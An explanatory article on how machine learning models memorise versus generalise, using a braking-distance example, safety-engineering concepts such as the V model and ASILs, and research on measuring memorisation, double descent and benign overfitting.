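# Memorisation and generalisation in machine learning, and why they complicate safety validation

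## What is the difference between memorising and generalising, and what must safety validation show?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. It can match its examples by memorising, which means storing something particular to each one, or by generalising, which means learning a rule that also holds for cases outside the collection. Many models do some of both. The difference matters when deciding whether a learned component is safe enough for a car or an aircraft, because the component will meet situations its makers never collected, and its score on familiar situations does not show how well it will handle new ones. Safety engineers have traditionally gained confidence in a component by writing down what it must do, building it, and testing it against what they wrote. Applying that method to learned components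 requires some terms from both fields.

### The terms of machine learning

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. A straight line has two, and a large neural network has billions. The *training set* is the collection of examples used to set the parameters. Each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "pedestrian" or a speed with a measured braking distance. The *training loss* measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones across the training set. For quantities such as distances, practitioners usually average the squared errors. They then lower the loss by gradient descent, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as repeatedly adjusting the parameters towards the combination with the lowest loss.

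A low training loss is easy to achieve, since a list of the training answers has a loss of zero. Users want *generalisation*, which is correct behaviour on cases that were not in the training set. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) defines the training loss for a model f, a loss function L and n training examples as (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)). It defines the risk as R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))], the average loss over every case the model might meet, weighted by how common each case is. The *generalisation gap* is the risk minus the training loss. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that if training has already made the loss small, this gap is the only remaining concern.

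Practitioners can't compute the risk exactly because they don't have the whole population of cases, so they estimate it. They set some examples aside before training as a *held-out test set*, then average the trained model's errors on them. Bandeira and colleagues warn that test error minus training error is only a stand-in for the true gap. Confusing the two can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and changes in the conditions of use.

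*Overfitting* means fitting chance details of the training set in a way that raises error on new cases. For example, a high-degree polynomial can pass through all of a dozen noisy measurements but swing wildly between them. A model *memorises* a training example when it fits that example by storing something specific to it, so that it would probably get the example wrong if the example had not been in the training set. Researchers can estimate this by retraining the model without the example. Unlike overfitting, memorisation may or may not raise error on new cases.

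The held-out test also assumes that the training and test cases come independently from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of conditions in the same proportions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) asks why anyone should expect data from one distribution to help predict outcomes in a different one. Google calls data that meet the assumption "the ideal gas of machine learning", a useful construct that almost never occurs exactly in the real world. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions that produced the data and the conditions of use.

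### Two learners and one stopping distance

A car braking from speed v with constant deceleration a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. If a is 7 m/s², a plausible figure for hard braking on a dry road, this distance is v²/14, ignoring reaction time. Two learners receive the same 1,000 pairs of speed and distance, with speeds evenly spaced from 0 to 20 m/s (72 km/h) and no measurement error.

The storing learner keeps all 1,000 pairs. Given a new speed, it finds the nearest stored speed and returns the distance stored with it. The formula learner assumes that distance equals a constant times v² and fits that one constant, which comes out at 1/14. Both have a training loss of zero.

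An examiner tests both learners on a few hundred new speeds from the same range. The stored speeds are about 0.02 m/s apart, so every new speed is within about 0.01 m/s of a stored one. Stopping distance rises fastest at the top of the range, by about 2.9 m for each extra metre per second. The storing learner's worst error is therefore about 0.01 × 2.9 m, or 3 cm, and its average error is under 1 cm. Both learners would meet any sensible pass mark, but the test doesn't cover the higher speeds the car reaches on a motorway.

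| Speed (m/s) | True distance, and the formula learner's answer (m) | Storing learner's answer (m) | Storing learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 10.81 | 10.79 | 1 cm |
| 19.99 | 28.54 | 28.57 | 3 cm |
| 25 | 44.64 | 28.57 | 16 m |
| 35 | 87.50 | 28.57 | 59 m |

At 35 m/s the nearest stored speed is still 20 m/s, so the answer is 28.6 m again. A car travelling at 35 m/s that began braking 28.6 m from an obstacle would hit it at nearly 29 m/s, a little over 100 km/h.

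In this noiseless example, a test precise enough to detect a 3 cm error would separate the two learners. But real braking distances vary by far more than 3 cm from one stop to the next, and storing more pairs shrinks the error. With 10,000 stored pairs, the worst error inside the range falls to 3 mm, while the answer at 35 m/s stays the same. For practical purposes, a test from the same range cannot distinguish the two learners.

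*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on the further training of language models, gives a general version of this split. It bounds the shortfall between training and use by the sum of two terms and a small residual. The first term covers new cases from the training distribution and shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The second covers the move to a different distribution. It depends on how far apart the two distributions are, so more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

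The storing learner generalises to thousands of speeds it never received, with errors of at most 3 cm. It doesn't depend much on any single pair, because if one is deleted, it uses a neighbouring pair instead, with an error of at most 6 cm. Whether a model generalises therefore depends on which cases count. The formula learner succeeds at 35 m/s because of an assumption that somebody supplied. The data below 20 m/s don't rule out a curve that flattens at 21 m/s, and if the true curve did flatten there, the formula learner would be the one that failed.

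Neural networks usually do neither of these things. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the curve x², which has the same shape as the stopping-distance formula, using inputs from −3 to 3, and then tested them from −6 to 6. All the networks fitted the curve almost exactly inside the training range and deviated from it immediately outside. The way they deviated depended on the activation function, the non-linear step that each unit of the network applies. With ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the network continued in a straight line. With a sigmoid, which levels off at both ends, the output flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the true value is 36 at both −6 and 6. A ReLU network that had fitted the stopping curve up to 20 m/s and then continued along its slope would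 give about 71 m at 35 m/s, which is much better than 28.6 m but still 16 m short.

ReLU networks tend to extrapolate in straight lines. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved this for a simplified class of two-layer networks in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. In their experiments with ordinary ReLU networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions along any direction outside the training range. The networks extrapolated linear targets well when the training data covered every direction, but badly when one input had stayed constant or had taken only one sign. Accuracy beyond the training range therefore depends on whether the target continues in the same shape as the network's predictions, which can't be inferred from the in-range score. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives conditions under which the same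 trained classifier is highly accurate under one test distribution and not under another.

Some failures are hard to notice. Some networks with many inputs drift towards a constant answer as the input becomes less familiar, and that answer is roughly the best single guess for the training data. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous than a runaway prediction, because a plausible middling number raises less suspicion. The storing learner's 28.6 m is similarly plausible because it would be a good stopping distance for a slower car.

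With a single input, it is easy to see that 35 lies outside the range from 0 to 20. A camera image consists of millions of numbers, so it is much harder to tell whether it lies outside the range of familiar examples. This matters because, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes in comparing test sets to intelligence tests, inferring the expected error on future cases from a score always requires supporting assumptions. For the storing learner, someone would have to state the assumption that the car never exceeds 20 m/s and make sure it holds.

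### The terms of safety engineering

Safety engineers put such statements in a *requirement*, a written statement of what a component must do, precise enough to check. Work on an emergency braking function written by hand, without machine learning, starts from one. The requirement might be that, at any speed v up to 40 m/s, the function must command full braking if and only if the gap to a stationary obstacle is at most v²/14 + 5 metres. The code then only has to compare the measured gap with that expression. The tests also follow directly from the requirement. At 20 m/s the threshold is 33.6 m, so the function must brake at a gap of 33 m and must not brake at 34 m. At 35 m/s the threshold is 92.5 m, so the tester tries 92 m and 93 m.

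*Verification* means checking that a component meets its written requirements, here by running those tests and reviewing the code. *Traceability* means having documented links between each requirement and its design, code and test, in both directions. In practice, each requirement has a number that also appears in the design document, beside the line of code and in the test record. An auditor can then find requirements that nobody tested and code that isn't linked to any requirement.

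The *V model* organises this work for a whole system. Down the left arm of the V, engineers go from the needs of the complete vehicle to system requirements, then to an architecture, then to the design of single units, with the code at the bottom. Up the right arm, they test single units, then units working together, then the system, then the finished vehicle. Each level of testing checks the requirements or design at the same level on the left arm. The 33-metre and 34-metre tests are low on the right arm and check the design of the braking unit. Near the top, a track trial with a real car and a foam obstacle checks the requirement that the car should not run into stationary things. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, follows this model. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) say the model is valuable because it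 ties each type of testing to a particular requirement or design document. They contrast this with the common habit of treating software testing as a bug hunt, in which a team tests the system, patches what fails and tests again.

*Validation* is the broader check of whether the system is safe and fit for its actual use, including whether the requirements were right. The braking function can meet its requirements and still be unsafe. Suppose that on a wet road the car can decelerate at only 4 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs 50 m to stop, but the function follows the requirement and waits until the gap is 33.6 m. The car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. The code has no bug, every test passes, and the trace from requirement to test is complete, but the requirement wrongly assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s².

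The engineers could rewrite the requirement for wet roads. They could also restrict the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, to dry paved roads and speeds up to 40 m/s, and then ensure that the function hands over or slows the car outside those conditions. For a learned component, the domain also describes what the data should cover. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) therefore starts with the whole system, covering how people will operate it, where, and which functions it comprises, and then derives a domain for the machine-learning part. By that standard, the storing learner is sound in a vehicle that cannot exceed 20 m/s, but in a car with a domain up to 40 m/s it has no data for half the speed range.

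How much of this work a component needs depends on its *integrity level* or *assurance level*, a grade of rigour based on how bad a failure would be. Road vehicles use automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. ASILs also depend on how often the dangerous situation occurs and whether a driver could still control it. Aircraft use design assurance levels (DALs) from E to A, with A the strictest. To handle software errors at ASIL C, for example, ISO 26262 highly recommends graceful degradation, in which a failing system keeps a reduced service going. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, a separate channel that does the same job.

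Testing cannot cover every speed and gap, even for the hand-written function. Nobody tested it at 27.4 m/s, but engineers trust it there because they can read the comparison in the code and see that it treats 27.4 like 20 and 35. The tests confirm reasoning that engineers can already see in the code. *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2018) argues that automated vehicles whose design and requirements are only implicit in training data should also "pass the right tests for the right reason". The storing learner passed its test for a reason that stopped applying at 20 m/s. What evidence would show that a learned component behaves safely on cases nobody has tried?

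## How can memorisation be measured?

Part of that evidence might come from measuring memorisation directly. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, mostly to explain how neural networks learn and to study privacy and copyright. The methods differ in what access they need to the model and its data.

### Retraining without one example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a formal definition for models that assign labels to inputs, such as "pedestrian" to a photograph. Let S be the training set, A the training procedure, and xᵢ and yᵢ the input and label of example i. If h is the trained model, the label memorisation of example i is

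mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i].

These are probabilities because training involves chance. For instance, the parameters usually start at random values, so two runs on the same data can produce different models.

Suppose engineers train 100 networks on street photographs, including one of a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, and 96 of the networks label it correctly. They train another 100 without that photograph, and only 21 label it correctly. The photograph's score is 0.96 − 0.21 = 0.75. An ordinary picture of someone crossing the road might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because networks can learn to label it from the other pictures. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when its score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

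When averaged over the training set, the first probability is the training accuracy and the second is the accuracy on examples outside the training data. The average score therefore equals the generalisation gap, in expectation over possible training sets. A network that correctly labels every training image and 76% of new ones has an average score of about 0.24.

Measuring the scores directly takes a great deal of computation. To estimate one score with a standard deviation of σ, a researcher needs roughly 1/σ² training runs without that example, so n examples need n/σ² runs. With 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is 5 million runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) cut this to a few thousand by training each network on a random 70% of the data. Out of 4,000 such networks, about 2,800 are trained on any given image and 1,200 are not, so the same networks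 can be used to estimate the score of every image. The resulting score is similar to Feldman's, but averaged over smaller training sets.

"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) scores each training image by how much more likely a network is to label it correctly when the image is included in training than when it is left out. It estimates these scores using 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 images scored above 0.25. In ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

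Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained one network on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This method found 38 CIFAR-100 images with a memorisation score above 0.25, because most of the memorisation was already in the earlier layers. An assessor who relied on the shortcut would have concluded that the network memorised almost nothing.

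Even the full measurement can miss storage. If answers within 10 cm count as right, every pair in the storing learner from the braking example scores zero, because the learner can use a neighbouring pair when one is deleted. Exact duplicates can also hide storage, since deleting one copy leaves the other in the training set. The score also describes a training procedure and a dataset, not the particular network a manufacturer installs in a car.

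### Extracting text from language models

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so researchers usually study its outputs. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes memorisation in the model from copying in its outputs. A model has memorised a piece of training data if somebody could reconstruct an exact or nearly exact copy of that data from the model by any means. *Extraction* happens when a user deliberately prompts the model for such a copy and gets it. *Regurgitation* is any output that copies training data, whether or not the user wanted a copy.

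In a typical extraction test, the researcher gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it continues the passage correctly. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's minimum match length as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A model can often complete shorter passages because they are common phrases.

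In the most striking success, reported in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Meta's 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. But the generated text named characters who were not in the prompt, so the model had retained something from the novel or from writing about it.

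A failed extraction doesn't prove that the model has not memorised the passage. The result depends partly on how tokens are picked. If a model gives 49 tokens of a passage a probability of 0.99 each, but gives one token only 0.4 and ranks another above it, always picking the likeliest token will never reproduce the passage. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities will reproduce it in about one try in four, since 0.4 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.24. A different prompt might also work, or the output might be a near-copy that a strict comparison rejects. Commercial services often filter outputs, which can hide memorised text without removing it from the model.

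Conversely, a successful match can overstate memorisation. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries from after its training data ends. OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data and about 1.8% of the unseen ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore just predictable text.

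Their method turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher computes the model's probability of generating the candidate passage and each of N unseen passages. The p-value is (1 + the number of unseen passages that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1). If 4 of 999 unseen passages do, the p-value is 5/1,000. The researcher claims memorisation if the p-value is no higher than a false-alarm rate chosen beforehand, such as 1%. The test works only if the comparison passages are truly unseen and similar in kind to the candidate, and a passage that fails it may still be memorised. For 50-token passages from books, the probability above which Llama 3.1 70B was judged to have memorised a passage ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would therefore count as memorised, even though the model would generate it only about once in 10²⁰ attempts,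 which is too rare to observe in practice.

It is harder still to tell where a correct fact came from. *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in language models (Hartmann, Suri et al., 2023), gives the example of training documents which state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X. If a model correctly names A's university, its output doesn't show whether it combined those two facts or stored the answer from a third document.

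### Guessing what was in the training set

In *membership inference*, an investigator tries to work out whether a given example was in the training set. The simplest method relies on models usually having a lower loss on their training examples than on other examples. The investigator chooses a cutoff and guesses that every example with a loss below it was in the set. Hartmann and colleagues note that success implies that the model has memorised something about the example but doesn't reveal what.

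In *attribute inference*, by contrast, the investigator has part of a record and uses the model to fill in the rest. A model might supply a patient's missing diagnosis because it stored that record, or because the diagnosis is common among similar patients. To tell these apart, the investigator needs a second model trained without the record, as in Feldman's comparison.

Membership inference gets harder as the training set grows. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried the cutoff method on a model with 1.56 billion parameters. They report F1 scores, which account for both missed members and false alarms. A score of 0.5 here is equivalent to guessing. The method scored 0.96 with 18.9 million training examples and 0.55 with 171 million. Their fitted formula predicts that it does no better than guessing on modern language models, which train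 on at least 100 tokens per parameter. This applies to the average example, so unusual examples might still be detectable. In some of their smaller experiments, membership inference scored 0.97 while extraction recovered nothing, so it can be possible to detect that an example was in the training set even when extraction fails to recover it.

### Counting stored information in bits

Morris and colleagues also measured memorisation as an amount of information. If a model gives a text the probability p, a compression program can use the model to encode that text in about −log₂ p bits. A model can shorten the code by storing the text, but also by learning the language it is written in. To separate the two, they use a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the data. For ordinary text, this is a model trained on much more of it. They define the *unintended memorisation* of a text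 x as

mem(x) = −log₂ p_ref(x) − (−log₂ max{p_ref(x), p_model(x)}).

If a text takes 120 bits to encode with the reference model and 90 with the model under study, the unintended memorisation is 30 bits. If the model under study takes 125 bits, the unintended memorisation is zero. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A reference model that can do arithmetic also assigns a high probability to the right answer, so a correct answer adds little to the measured memorisation. With a weaker reference model, the same arithmetic skill would count as memorisation.

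To measure how much a model can hold, the researchers trained models on data with nothing to generalise. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. No sequence contains information about another, so a model can encode a sequence in fewer bits only by storing it. The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. As the dataset grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models that use 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those that use 32-bit numbers, and the paper's headline figure is about 3.6.

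One of the models had 6.86 million parameters and stored 3.65 bits in each, for a total of 25 million bits, or about 3.1 megabytes. That is enough for roughly 35,600 of the random sequences. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold 3.6 gigabytes. Such a model may train on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token, so it could store only a tiny part of its training text word for word. But this extrapolates to a model 400 times larger than any in the random-data experiment. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* warns against treating 3.6 bits as a general fact about commercial models, because they are trained so differently. A model with a low average could also still memorise a whole *Harry Potter* novel.

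Morris and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, memorisation of individual examples declined as the dataset grew beyond the model's capacity. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached that capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room to store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads it to generalise.

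Other experiments suggest that a model can generalise before it has used all its capacity to memorise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on division in modular arithmetic. Some learned the rule straight away, although they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) used an invented grammar that allows exactly 2 million sentences. A model that has learned only the grammar, and learned it perfectly, needs log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits to encode each sentence, so any shorter code must come from storing particular sentences. Early in training, the code lengths for training sentences and new sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits. Later, the larger models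 went below 20.93 bits on training sentences and got worse on new ones. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Morris and colleagues, who varied the amount of data, whereas Wang and colleagues followed individual models through training.

Estimates of capacity also vary. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-sequence experiment on LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Song and Ye measured how many random labels their transformers could store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an earlier estimate for factual knowledge, based on artificial facts.

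| Measurement | What the model stored | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, whole models | Random sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters on a small model | Random sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Earlier estimate cited by Li | Artificial facts | About 2 |
| Song and Ye, small transformers | Random labels | 0.785 |

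An adapter stores less per parameter partly because it can only act through the unchanged network around it. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of nearly equal size in different parts of the network. Adapters on the layers that process each token position separately stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while those on the attention layers, which combine information across positions, stored 2.03. In another test, the unchanged network had random parameters and could not produce confident predictions, which limited the adapter to 0.71 bits per parameter. Adding one trainable number to rescale the output raised that to 3.23. Measurements after 16,000 training steps were 14% to 34% lower than after 256,000.

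The low figure for small transformers is probably due largely to the task. Song and Ye counted only the label at the end of each four-token input, which carries fewer than 8 bits, while Morris and colleagues counted all 704 bits of a sequence. Bits per parameter therefore depends on the architecture, the training and the kind of data, so engineers can't look up the value for a new component.

### What a safety assessor could use

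The measures differ greatly in what an assessor would need from the developer.

| Measure | Data needed | Access needed | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label memorisation | The full training set, with labels | The training procedure | Thousands of runs |
| Extraction | Candidate passages and similar unseen ones | Outputs, or token probabilities for the statistical test | None |
| Membership inference | Candidates, and known cases for setting the cutoff | The model's loss or confidence | None |
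| Unintended memorisation | The training examples of interest | Probabilities from the model and a reference model | None, if a reference model exists |
| Capacity | Random data | The architecture and training procedure | Many runs |

None of these strictly requires access to the model's weights (its parameters), but anyone who has the weights can compute losses and probabilities that a commercial service may not disclose.

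For a pedestrian detector, label memorisation is probably the most useful measure, and the developer already has the data and training code to compute it. A high score means that the network would probably get an image wrong if it had not trained on it. An assessor could check high-scoring images for wrong labels and ask the developer to collect more images like them. Membership inference could help check whether supposedly held-out images were in the training set, although a negative result would not prove that they were absent.

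These measures cannot certify that a behaviour generalises, because they concern what a model retained from its training examples, and a certificate would have to cover cases outside them. Average label memorisation equals the generalisation gap, but only for new cases from the same distribution as the training set. For example, at a tolerance of 10 cm, the storing learner has no gap below 20 m/s but fails at motorway speeds.

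A model can also learn a wrong rule without memorising anything. Deleting any one training pair leaves the formula learner unchanged, so its label memorisation is zero even if the formula gives the wrong stopping distances above 20 m/s.

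## Why do neural networks memorise, and how can they generalise at the same time?

In the braking example, one program stored cases and another learned a formula. A neural network can do both with the same parameters, which older theory gave little reason to expect. The usual advice was to keep a model so small or constrained that it couldn't store its training set and had to find patterns instead. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's warning that a perfect fit to the training data is a sign of overfitting and usually means poor results on new cases.

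### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this view in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. Nothing in a photograph could then help predict its label, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. They did the same with ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes. They trained standard image networks on the true labels and on the random ones. The results below are for training without *regularisation*, which means techniques that discourage a model from fitting its data too closely.

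| Data and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

With random labels, test accuracy was necessarily no better than guessing, but the networks fitted the training set surprisingly easily. The researchers didn't change the training settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Networks even fitted images made of random pixels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. Their version of CIFAR-10 would require about 102,000 weights by this formula, and the network in the table had 1.65 million.

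A network that could memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels still classified 86% of new photographs correctly when it was trained on true labels. Its size and training procedure were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference by themselves, and neither can any error guarantee that depends only on capacity. Regularisation wasn't essential, but it raised test accuracy from 86% to 89% on CIFAR-10 and from 60% to 78% on ImageNet, where 60% was already hundreds of times better than chance.

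### Patterns usually come before exceptions

The experiment shows that networks can memorise everything, but not that they do so when the labels contain patterns. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared the two situations by training 100 networks for a single pass through the data, each from a different random start. On real data, the networks classified many examples correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. This suggests that they had learned shared patterns, which fit some examples better than others. On random inputs, the examples differed in difficulty no more than expected by chance.

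The researchers then gave between 20% and 80% of the training examples random labels. Accuracy on held-out examples peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it went on to fit the random labels. This is probably because gradient descent combines the adjustments from all the examples. Thousands of ordinary frog pictures produce similar adjustments, while a frog labelled "ship" produces one that few other examples reinforce. Developers can take advantage of this order by ending training when held-out accuracy stops improving, which is called *early stopping*.

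In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) followed the same process inside small language models. They trained a transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the sums a wrong answer. At first, the model got the first digit of the correct answer right for nearly all of those 5%, even though its training data never contained the correct answers. After about 5,000 training steps, it began to switch to the wrong answers in the data. By the end, it reproduced almost all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

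Du and colleagues then extracted a provisional answer from each layer of the trained model. For the sums with wrong labels, the provisional answer at an intermediate layer was correct about 50% of the time and matched the stored wrong answer about 10% of the time. By the last layer, it was correct about 0% of the time and matched the wrong answer about 100% of the time. The model was doing the addition and then overriding the result. In a second task, about chains of relationships between people, the researchers removed an intermediate step of the reasoning from the model's internal state, and its recall of stored wrong answers got worse too. In these models, at least, memorised exceptions depend partly on the general rule. However, the tasks had clean rules and little noise, and Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse eventually as the share of wrong labels rises.

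### Why a larger model can overfit less

In the textbook warning, a model's error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows. The error first falls, because the model can express more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues went past the end of this curve by training models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Test error followed the U and peaked at 10,000 adjustable features, where the model could only just fit every training image and classified new digits no better than chance. As the researchers added more features, the error fell again and ended up lower than at the bottom of the U. This second fall gives *double descent* its name, and the size at which a model can first fit all its training data exactly is called the *interpolation threshold*.

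Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose we have n = 1,000 training examples, and each label contains a random measurement error with variance σ². Each example has one useful feature and p useless ones, which are tiny independent Gaussian random numbers. Below the threshold, where there are fewer features than examples, ordinary least squares gives a single best fit. Above it, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Fitting the measurement errors increases the squared error on new cases by about σ²p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and about σ²n/(p − n − 1) above it.

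| Useless features | Does the model fit every label exactly? | Added error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 0.11σ² |
| 900 | No | 9.1σ² |
| 1,000 | Yes, only just | No finite average |
| 1,100 | Yes | 10σ² |
| 2,000 | Yes | 1.0σ² |
| 11,000 | Yes | 0.10σ² |
| 101,000 | Yes | 0.01σ² |

Near the threshold, essentially only one set of coefficients fits the data. These coefficients are huge, and they produce the right totals on the training examples but wildly wrong ones elsewhere. With 101,000 useless features, the procedure can spread each measurement error over many tiny coefficients. Their contributions add up to exactly that error on the training example, but almost cancel on a new example because its useless features have different random values. The model therefore stores every measurement error with little effect on its other answers.

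In this example, the largest model performs only about as well as a very small one would. Belkin and colleagues' models did better because the extra features also helped to describe digits. Their explanation is that a larger model can fit the same data with a smoother function. In a demonstration with ten data points, the size of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve was visibly smoother.

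Small coefficients only partly explain generalisation. In a linear model, gradient descent started from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. But Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing the MNIST images cut the test error of such a fit from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the size of its coefficients rose from 220 to 390.

Double descent also means that more data can make a model worse. If the model with 2,000 useless features trains on 1,900 examples instead of 1,000, it is close to the threshold, and the added error rises from 1.0σ² to about 19σ². *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) analyses this effect, which researchers have also observed in deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes a similar rise and fall in error as training continues.

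It is less clear how much double descent matters in practice. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it is not expected with early stopping and generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. It also occurs outside neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces it in a linear model and traces it back at least three decades before its recent revival. The mathematics is rigorous for simple models, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that a complete theory is still missing.

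### When fitting noise does little harm

Researchers call overfitting *benign* when a model fits noisy labels exactly and its error on new cases still approaches the lowest achievable level. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) derives when this happens for the smallest exact fit. The data must have many more unimportant directions than training examples, so that the noise can spread out across them. The variances of those directions must also add up to much less than the number of examples, or part of the real pattern will be fitted to them. In the example above, if the useless features' variances add up to 10 and the useful feature has a variance of 1, the useful coefficient shrinks by about 1%. If they add up to 1,000, it shrinks by half.

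These conditions are demanding. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that, for some other ways of choosing among the exact fits, whether overfitting is benign can depend sharply on whether the data are Gaussian. Many of the positive results also assume that the number of input dimensions grows with the number of examples, but a camera has a fixed number of pixels however many photographs it takes.

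Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore asked what happens to a model's error on a fixed task as the training data grow without limit. Besides benign overfitting, they define *catastrophic* overfitting, in which the model ends up no better than random guessing or its error grows without bound. A high-degree polynomial forced through every noisy point behaves this way. *Tempered* overfitting lies in between, with the error settling above the best achievable level. A simple example is a storing learner that copies the label of the nearest stored photograph. If 10% of its labels are wrong at random, about 10% of its answers on an otherwise easy task will be wrong, however many photographs it stores.

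Mallinar and colleagues found that ordinary deep networks are tempered too. They flipped some of the labels in a set of training images, then trained a network to tell animals from vehicles until it fitted every label. Flipping more labels led to more errors on new images, and larger training sets didn't remove the effect. Networks whose training was stopped early were benign. A network trained until it fits every label will therefore probably make some errors in use because of wrong training labels, even with a great deal of data.

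### Why storing rare cases can raise accuracy

Benign overfitting explains why memorisation might be harmless, but not why it would be useful. Feldman points out that in the problems where theorists have proved benign overfitting, methods that don't fit the noise do at least as well. He argues that memorisation is useful because real data have a *long tail*. A class such as "pedestrian" is a mixture of many subpopulations, including adults on pavements, people pushing bicycles and people in costumes. A few of these are common and a great many are rare, so a training set will contain some of them exactly once.

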